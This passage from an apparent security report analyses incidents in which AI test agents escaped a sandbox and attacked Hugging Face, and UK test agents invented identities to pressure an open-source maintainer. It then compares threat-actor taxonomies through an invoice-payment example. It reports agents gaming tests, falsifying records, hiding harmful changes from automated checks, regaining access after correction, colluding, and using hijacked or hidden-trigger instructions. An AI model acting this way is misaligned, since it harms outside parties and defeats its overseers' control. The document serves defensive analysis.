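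Few of the other 500 agents seem to have refused to join the attack. Most had probably finished earlier or arrived too late. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that called the attack malicious and stayed out, and another that decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but otherwise carried on. Before the attack, agents on the board had spent much of their effort replacing the test's target programs with easier ones, falsifying records and gathering information about the scorer.

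In both accounts of the motive, the agents were trying to get a passing score, but the accounts differ on how. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. Wijk's team had a language model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' work. The team did not have time to check these labels carefully, and a record of another agent's attempt could serve both purposes.

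Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to pick out suspicious events, raised the alarm, and the company locked the agents out on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, described an attack by an autonomous agent system. The company did not know who was behind the attack, but suspected that the system used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model without any. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

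OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity in its own systems. Files left by the agents contained credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out, OpenAI had missed or failed to act on earlier signs. Agents had been using an improvised message board since May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of the package service. They rebuilt it and resumed the tests two days later.

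### Why none of the five classes fits well

Hugging Face saw strangers using other people's credentials. Its first description of the attack would have fit GTG-1002 equally well, and only OpenAI's records showed that nobody had ordered it.

A human-operator adversary uses control of an agent to do harm. OpenAI's staff had that control, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier asks why the US authorities are not charging OpenAI under the computer fraud law, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that also got out of its creator's control. OpenAI may well be responsible for the damage, since it weakened the safeguards and restarted the tests, but that would make it careless rather than hostile.

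None of the reports describes an outsider steering the agents, so they were not compromised in the usual sense either. The message board did work a little like prompt injection, because agents read text from strangers there and changed course. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that the recipients may have taken these for instructions. But the agents that founded the board were looking for ways to cheat before it had any messages, so deleting the messages would have broken up the collaboration without removing its cause.

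The agents did gain the powers of an infrastructure adversary. They controlled OpenAI's package service at times, and one replaced a trusted piece of software there with its own version, although OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it. They acquired this access while pursuing a passing score, so it does not explain why they started.

A malicious agent does harm because its maker or owner designed it to, but nobody designed these agents to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public with stronger safeguards. Wijk and colleagues understand that the research model was not deliberately built to display dangerous behaviour, as some models are for research.

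### Faulty or malicious?

There is a fair case for the remaining category, the faulty agent. The agents had been given broken tasks, misunderstood how OpenAI would score them and attacked Hugging Face to try to pass a test. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

But a faulty agent tries to do its assigned task. The task here was to exploit a particular flaw, and the agents often wrote that they were doing something else that was out of bounds. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". The coding agents at Replit and PocketOS also broke explicit rules, but most of the evidence of what they understood came from their answers afterwards. Reasoning written during the work is better evidence, though it may still omit part of what influenced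 the model.

Three kinds of behaviour make the agents look more like deliberate adversaries, although each has another possible explanation.

| Behaviour | What the agents did | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Gave harmful changes to Hugging Face's code harmless descriptions; falsified the record of some commands in at least 96 transcripts | The falsified commands were small tests, and the agents mostly reasoned about deceiving automated checks, not people |
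| Persistence after correction | Reached the internet again within two days of OpenAI rebuilding the package service | These were new runs, and closing a gap is not the same as telling an agent to stop |
| Coordination | Attacked together; some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for others | Copies of a model trained for teamwork may cooperate without intending to harm anyone |

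Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. Some agents wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had nobody to tell.

Yet the agents sometimes accepted limits. One asked the board whether it could e-mail the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). The first agent complied, even though it had a hacked machine it could use and no human was enforcing the veto.

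When security checks blocked these agents, they looked for other routes, much as human attackers do. Defenders therefore cannot assume that a faulty agent won't study their defences to get around them. A firm that counted the break-in as an ordinary error and estimated future risk from past accidents would prepare for the wrong kind of threat.

### What the investigations could not settle

OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine the agents' actions and reasoning. Their scope did not include how training had produced those actions and reasoning, whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine such questions after an incident, and that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

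OpenAI had shut down the research model and restricted access to it, so Wijk and colleagues could not question it. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant they could not run the model on tasks it could solve, or with an explicit order to stop. Those runs would have helped to show whether the model was reacting to broken tests or had a more general disposition. OpenAI also removed some details about the model's training from the researchers' report to protect its intellectual property.

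The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reporting on. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had submitted a malicious change under a false description. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Someone using a different tool should therefore recheck the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans.

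Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not determine why. Most of the attack's coordinators were among them and probably never submitted an answer. Nobody knows how far they would have gone if they had kept running.

### The UK tests, where the internet was open

Two weeks later, agents caused a similar incident without having to escape. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reported. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents using GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

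*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, dates the activity to 25–28 July and says that the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

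The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some of the models' safeguards. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Going online was therefore no sign of bad intent, whereas the OpenAI agents had to break through a barrier to do it. The vague instructions also give the UK agents a better excuse for some of what they did, but hardly for inventing people to put pressure on a stranger. Wijk and colleagues seldom found the OpenAI agents deceiving humans in this way, and one of those agents had vetoed even a polite e-mail.

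The worse deception therefore occurred in the incident with the weaker barrier. A firm that judged intent by whether an agent had escaped would rank the two incidents wrongly for deception. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes the institute as finding "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" of a severity it had not expected.

The rates of misbehaviour in the UK runs and among OpenAI's agents are not directly comparable. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8% of the UK runs, and at most about 6% of OpenAI's agents used the message board. But using a message board is a much milder offence than targeting a real person, and agents that recruit one another are not independent cases. The UK figures also do not show that Mythos 5 is more prone to unsanctioned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol, unless both models had a similar number of runs.

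On 28 July, the institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems, then stopped the tests and isolated the affected systems. OpenAI did not know its agents had been in Hugging Face until a week after they were locked out. Open internet access is riskier in principle, but an organisation that expects its agents to go online may watch the connection more closely than one that relies on a sandbox to contain them.

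Both incidents took place in tests of hacking ability with weakened safeguards, so neither shows how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. OpenAI reports from preliminary experiments that the instructions and software it uses in its products can reduce by a factor of more than 100 the attacks on outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked that figure.

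### Where the intent came from

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues propose recording whether a harmful intent came from people, the model's training, or both, because the right place to intervene depends on the source. Anthropic could respond to GTG-1002 by banning accounts because the intent came from the account holders, but a ban would not have helped with ExploitGym.

OpenAI's own review points to training as a cause. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to read the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. The review found that such cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the research model. Agents also occasionally learned to communicate through channels they had not been given. The rate of such communication stayed roughly constant in the training run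 OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

"Both" is probably the best entry for this incident. People gave the agents the goal of passing, included tasks that nobody could pass honestly and rewarded persistence. Training taught the agents that forbidden methods could work. OpenAI can therefore intervene in several places. It plans to use training rewards to discourage cheating, isolate its tests more strictly and have software monitor the agents' written reasoning.

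OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans, but catching a known incident in hindsight is easier than catching an unfamiliar one in time. The monitor also depends on agents continuing to write down what they intend. These agents worked hard to disguise their actions but seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning.

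### A sixth class, or a scale of behaviour

One way to account for such incidents is to add a class of threat actor, the misaligned agent. It knowingly pursues a goal against its owner's wishes, or uses means its owner has forbidden, although nobody built or told it to do so. OpenAI described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

The best argument for a new class is that misaligned agents need a different repair. Restarting a hijacked agent from a clean state can fix it, but every fresh copy of a misaligned agent has the same tendency. Defenders have to keep a malicious agent's maker away from the system, whereas a misaligned agent's maker usually wants to fix it and may be the only one who can. A misaligned agent also has no hostile person behind it to stop. A firm that classes such an agent as faulty will plan for isolated accidents, not for hundreds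 of copies looking for a way around the same control.

The alternative is to keep the five classes and grade an agent's apparent intent by its behaviour, including concealment, persistence after correction and coordination. Its main advantage is that an owner can observe behaviour during an incident, but not aims. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and still could not tell whether a person had ordered the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not say how the behaviour had arisen, even though they had the agents' written reasoning and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, and an ordinary firm will know much less.

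A scale also removes the need for a sharp line between careless and misaligned agents. Replit's agent ignored an order to change nothing and had earlier produced a fake algorithm, which might place it somewhere in the middle. But a low score cannot rule out misalignment, because a competent saboteur will avoid all three kinds of behaviour until it acts.

The sixth class is more useful when a firm is designing a system, because the designer has to decide what to guard against before there is any behaviour to grade. Once something has gone wrong, the scale is more useful for deciding how much to trust the agent.

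The payer in the invoice system could cause this problem without any attacker. Suppose the firm tells it to clear every invoice by Friday. One genuine invoice is for €15,000, and the finance officer, who has to sign transfers above €10,000, is away. The payer splits the amount into two transfers that need only its own signature. The bank rejects the second because it has the same invoice reference as the first.

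The payer's next action is the best evidence of how far the firm can trust it. If it reports the problem and waits, the firm can probably correct its instructions and keep using it. If it alters the reference so that the bank accepts the transfer, it has disguised a payment to get around a control that had just blocked that payment. The firm should then suspend the payer, inform the model's developer and examine any other agents that run on the same model. It should also change the assignment so that "could not pay" is an acceptable result.

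## How published threat models divide the same adversaries

The agents that broke into Hugging Face fit badly into five classes based on intent and access, but they might fit a classification based on something else. Published threat models sort adversaries by their position in the system, privileges or the risk they create. An event with several possible causes shows what each way of sorting leaves out.

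Suppose the firm in the invoice example owes a supplier €8,000, but the payer sends the money to a rival supplier whose account is also on the approved list. The reader may be faulty and have confused two invoices in the same context. The rival may have compromised the reader by hiding an instruction in an invoice, or the reader's vendor may have built it to divert payments to the rival. If the agents don't sign their messages, a thief who controls the queue may have changed the account number in transit. An administrator may also have edited the reader's instructions as a favour to the rival.

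### Position and privilege

In their review, Yang and colleagues give every attacker one of four starting positions. An external adversary controls content or services outside the system, and a user-level adversary acts through an authorised user interface. A member adversary controls one or more of the agents. An infrastructure adversary controls shared components, such as the coordinator, the message router or the defences themselves. Yang and colleagues use these positions to trace each attack from its entry point, through the interactions between agents, to the damage it causes.

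The rival who hides an instruction in an invoice starts as an external adversary. The dishonest vendor is a member adversary, and the thief with access to the message queue is an infrastructure adversary. The administrator who edits an agent's instructions is harder to place, because that is not ordinary use of a user interface. An honest mistake has no position because it involves no adversary.

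Classifying adversaries by position also groups cases that need different repairs. A rival who gains full control of the reader is in the same position as the reader's vendor, but cleaning the reader's memory removes only the rival's influence. This classification can also separate similar attacks. A hijacked orchestrator probably counts as infrastructure because it is a shared component, even if the attacker got in through the same kind of hidden text.

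*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) instead ranks adversaries by privilege. It proposes an economy in which agents with different owners vote on rules that become programs on a public blockchain. Its five classes, from least to most privileged, are a compromised single agent, a coalition of agents, an external attacker on the infrastructure, a compromised human principal and a compromised model provider.

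"Compromised" has a broader meaning in this scheme than elsewhere. The planned experiment represents single compromised agents with adversarial characters and free riders, which are hostile from the start and would count as malicious in the five classes. It has 200 agents, 15% of them adversarial, and adds ten free riders and a voting bloc of five halfway through. It does not test the external attacker or the human principal, an owner who deliberately orders an agent to work against the system's goals. It tests the model provider only indirectly.

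The model provider deserves its high rank because it can affect every agent that uses its model at once. But actors can't always be ranked on a single scale of privilege. In the invoice system, the finance officer can sign a €30,000 transfer but cannot forge the checker's verdict, while a thief who controls an unprotected queue can do the opposite. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* leaves its six classes of actor unranked because a malicious operator and a malicious supplier open different routes of attack and require different controls.

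Ruan and Zhang respond to misconduct mainly by penalising the agent's owner, who has to deposit a stake. Cheating is unprofitable if the chance of detection, multiplied by the amount the owner would lose, exceeds the profit. If the chance of detection is 50% and the owner would lose a full €10,000 stake, a theft worth less than €5,000 is unprofitable. This could deter a dishonest vendor, and it gives an honest one a reason to fix a faulty agent. But a rival who hijacks somebody else's agent has no stake in it to lose. The human panel reviewing the evidence would have to recognise the hijacking to avoid punishing the victim.

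### Four meanings of a hijacked agent

Tallam uses "malicious agents" for agents that are compromised, misconfigured or working under manipulated delegation. An agent with a wrong setting is in the same category as a hijacked one, whatever its maker intended. Hostile users, hostile content, compromised tools and dishonest insiders are separate categories. An agent that misreads an account number falls outside the threat model, because Tallam treats the AI model's accuracy as out of scope.

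This merger makes sense for an architecture that limits what any agent may do, and for many of the permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed. It is less helpful after the agents make a payment that their permissions allowed, when the firm has to decide whether to change a setting, clean an agent's memory or drop a vendor.

Other papers classify adversaries differently. *SAGA* (2025), a design for managing agents through a central registry, lists agents that an adversary creates separately from legitimate agents that an adversary later takes over. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which deals with tracing agents to their owners, sorts harm by the operator's intent. It classifies prompt injection as unintentional harm because the operator did not want it, while acknowledging that the outside attacker is the immediate cause. The hijacked reader that Tallam classifies as a malicious agent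 therefore falls under unintentional harm in this scheme.

Trend Micro's 2024 series on "rogue AI" offered clearer terms. It distinguished accidental rogues from malicious ones, which somebody designed to attack, and from "subverted" ones, which an attacker has corrupted through poisoned training data or prompt injection. These three terms correspond closely to faulty, malicious and compromised agents. The series also considers whether a human or an AI caused the problem, whether by accident or on purpose, and whether before or after deployment. In the invoice example, timing would distinguish a vendor's hidden rule, added before deployment, from a rival's hidden text, added after it.

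### Rogue agents and risk categories

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, published a list for AI agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, describes the tenth risk, "Rogue Agents", as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". That description fits the agents in the Hugging Face break-in better than any of the five classes does. It fits the announcement's example, the Replit deletion, less well, because it is uncertain whether that agent meant to conceal anything.

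The first entry on the list, "Agent Goal Hijack", covers hijacked agents and gives EchoLeak as its example. Yet Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training course from a software security company, defines rogue agents as "malicious or compromised". PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* takes the Rogue Agents entry to cover an agent's behaviour after it starts to diverge from its purpose, whatever the cause. By that definition, the reader falls under Agent Goal Hijack when it obeys the hidden text and under Rogue Agents if it goes on diverting payments, so a firm that counts incidents by entry could count this one twice.

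*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner national agencies, also classifies risks rather than actors. It has categories for privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability.

Behaviour is the broadest of these categories by cause, covering error, misalignment, compromise and hostile users. It includes an agent that disables security updates because it has to maximise uptime, an agent that misrepresents its actions to avoid being shut down, and an agent that obeys planted text. In the category's main scenario, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and, while it is at it, "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to do both and complies.

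One case shows why that heading can still be useful. *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (GovTech Review, August 2026) reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The Australian authorities linked the case to the guidance's warning about agents that reach a goal by unintended shortcuts. The gym needs to block that shortcut whether the assistant misunderstood the rules or knowingly ignored them.

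The guidance's scenario for privilege risks resembles the wrong payment. An attacker compromises a minor tool used by a procurement agent that has far too many permissions. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The scenario begins in a shared component and ends with a hijacked agent, but the category's suggested remedy of fewer permissions applies to both kinds of compromise.

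The table shows where each scheme places the five classes. "Merged" means the scheme does not separate the class from another, and "missing" means the scheme has no category that covers the class.

| Scheme | Faulty | Compromised | Malicious | Infrastructure | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, by position | Missing | External at first; member after a takeover | Member; merged with compromised agents after a takeover | Infrastructure | User-level; no clear place for deployers and approvers |
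| Ruan and Zhang, by privilege | Missing | Single agent or coalition | Merged with compromised | External attacker; model provider | Human principal |
| Tallam, by source of threat | Misconfiguration merged with malicious; inaccuracy missing | Hostile content; then merged with malicious | Malicious agents | Connectors and tools; host machine missing | Users and insiders; merged with stolen accounts |
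| Sotiropoulos and colleagues for OWASP, by risk | Rogue agents; cascading failures | Goal hijack; memory poisoning | Rogue agents; merged with faulty | Messages between agents; supply chain | Missing as a separate entry |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, by risk | Behaviour; structure | Privilege; behaviour; merged with other classes | No category of its own | Privilege; design; structure | Behaviour; merged with other classes |

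Published threat models cover faulty agents and hostile human operators least well. A model that starts from an attacker's position has no natural place for accidents. Hostile operators are easily left out of lists of what can go wrong with agents, because their agents may work perfectly. A firm could use a list of risks to look for missing controls before an incident and a list of actors to decide whom to stop afterwards.

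### Finding the cause of the wrong payment

None of these classifications can identify the cause of the €8,000 payment by itself, because the bank statement would look the same in all five cases. The firm should first suspend the reader and the payer, and cancel the transfer if the bank is still holding it. It can then rule out causes, starting with the evidence that is easiest to check.

The firm first compares the record the payer received with a copy that the reader sent directly to the firm's backup. If the account numbers differ, somebody probably changed the record in the queue. The firm then has to repair the queue and review what passed through it. The reader can return to work once the firm confirms that nobody tampered with the reader itself.

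If the copies agree, the reader probably sent the wrong number, and the firm should check the reader's instructions and the attachments it read. A recent change to the instructions points to the administrator, or to someone using the administrator's account. The firm should then withdraw that access and restore the old instructions. Hidden text in one of the morning's attachments points to a hijacking, so the firm should clean the reader and reprocess the invoices it handled afterwards.

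If the firm finds neither, the reader may be faulty or malicious, which are the hardest causes to tell apart. The firm can rerun the reader on the same invoices, with a fresh context for each. If the error disappears, the reader may have mixed up the invoices, but it might also have a hidden trigger that depended on seeing those invoices together. The firm should keep the reader suspended until further tests show whether the errors keep favouring the rival.

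Signatures make a comparison of records more reliable but not conclusive. For example, *SAGA* includes an adversary that shares its keys and access tokens with another hostile agent, which can then contact a victim under the first agent's identity.

### What each class can do

The response also depends on what the adversary could have done before anyone noticed. The table compares the five classes on seven abilities, assuming each adversary has only the access that defines its class.

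| Ability | Faulty agent | Compromised agent | Malicious agent | Infrastructure adversary | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Whatever its role permits | The same, but the attacker must get the data out | Whatever its role permits | Everything in the shared component, unless encrypted | Whatever the person or their agents may see |
| Forge | Only false statements of its own | Messages in the hijacked agent's name | Messages in its own name; others' if identity checks are weak | Messages in any name, unless agents sign them | Little need, because the orders are genuine |
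| Adapt | Only to get past obstacles to its task | The attacker can revise the text between attempts | Can choose sabotage that the checks miss | Can change method as defences change | Can change orders, and sometimes the defences |
| Coordinate | Does not, though copies may share mistakes | One text can steer several agents | Can collude, or share a trigger without communicating | Can mislead many honest agents together | Can direct many agents or conspire with colleagues |
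| Persist | Until somebody fixes the cause | As long as the text remains within reach | Until removal, and possibly under a new name | Until expulsion, or longer with stolen keys | Until somebody withdraws the person's rights |
| Hide | Not deliberately, though its reports may be false | Can follow orders to keep quiet | Can do good work until the trigger appears | Can alter logs held in the component | Can pass off harm as authorised work |
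| Be repaired | Yes, by correction and a new test | Usually, by cleaning and a restart | Not reliably; replace it | The component can be rebuilt | The agents may need no repair |

No class is the most dangerous in every row, which is another reason not to rank them. A malicious checker can forge much less than a thief in the queue, but the firm can rebuild the queue and keep using it.

The misaligned agents in the Hugging Face break-in had abilities from several columns. A defender who placed them in only one column would have missed some of those abilities or some of the available fixes.

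### Adversaries that combine or change class

Suppose an employee who runs the rival supplier's sales agent tells it to put the hidden instruction in an invoice. The employee is the sales agent's hostile human operator but an outsider to the firm. The firm's reader is compromised, while the sales agent is doing what its operator wants. Blocking the sales agent would not be enough, because the employee could send the next invoice by hand. Tracing the payment to the reader's owner would identify only the victim.

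*Conflux* (2026) has a test that suits such combinations because nobody has to classify the adversary first. The system identifies every party whose input influenced an action and checks whether each had authority for that action at that moment. If any did not, the action counts as an escalation of privilege, even if the system does not recognise the hidden text as an attack.

Under this rule, a firm that gave its suppliers no authority at all could never pay them, because every genuine invoice influences a payment. The firm could instead authorise each supplier to influence only payments of its own invoices. The rival's invoice would then have no permission to influence a payment owed to somebody else, so the rule would stop the diverted €8,000 whether the reader had obeyed hidden text or confused the two invoices.

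The rule works only if the firm can tell which invoice influenced which payment. If the reader processes the whole morning's post in one context, any invoice might have influenced any later record, and the firm would have to block nearly everything. A fresh context for each invoice avoids this. The rule would not stop a reader that misreads a number without outside influence, or an administrator who has authority over the payment.

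An incident can also change class as it develops. In the agencies' scenario for structural risks, a small flaw makes agents hand the same subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false output, which others accept. One agent chooses a malicious tool, whose instructions compromise another agent and spread false information. The fault has become an attack, and correcting the original flaw will not remove the attacker. The agencies conclude, in a passage ASIS International quotes, that their categories of risk "can interact in unpredictable ways".

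*Agents of Chaos* sorts attacks by mechanism but acknowledges that the mechanisms can overlap in a compound incident. It records the attacker's access, entry point and goal, and the attack's persistence, separately. A firm could likewise record each step of a compound incident separately instead of looking for one label for the whole event.

The number of hostile agents can also change during an attack. Yang and colleagues point out that many tests keep membership and permissions fixed, whereas real systems may create new agents, redirect messages and delegate authority as they work. Suppose two of the firm's seven checkers are hostile, which is less than a third. If one of them creates three helpers that also vote, five of the ten voters are hostile. A guarantee that held at the start no longer applies, even though the attacker has not taken over another checker. The threat model therefore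 has to specify who may add members and whether new members can vote.

*Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) defines its adversary precisely. The adversary in its tests runs one agent with valid credentials, controls only what that agent's role may publish, and knows only public information and the content it legitimately receives. The threat model excludes stolen credentials, compromised machines, collusion and supply-chain attacks. The results therefore do not apply to a dishonest vendor who also controls the queue.

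A firm that runs a system for years also needs to record how each adversary's access could grow. Each entry should list the adversary's starting access and likely intent, the events that could extend that access, the other adversaries who could help, the evidence they could alter together, and the action that would end their access. The rival supplier's entry could begin with the right to send e-mail. If the rival hijacks the agent that reads the e-mail and obtains its signing key, the rival can sign false records from outside, even after the firm has cleaned the agent. The entry should therefore include replacing the key in the response to any hijacking, and name the person who can issue a new one.
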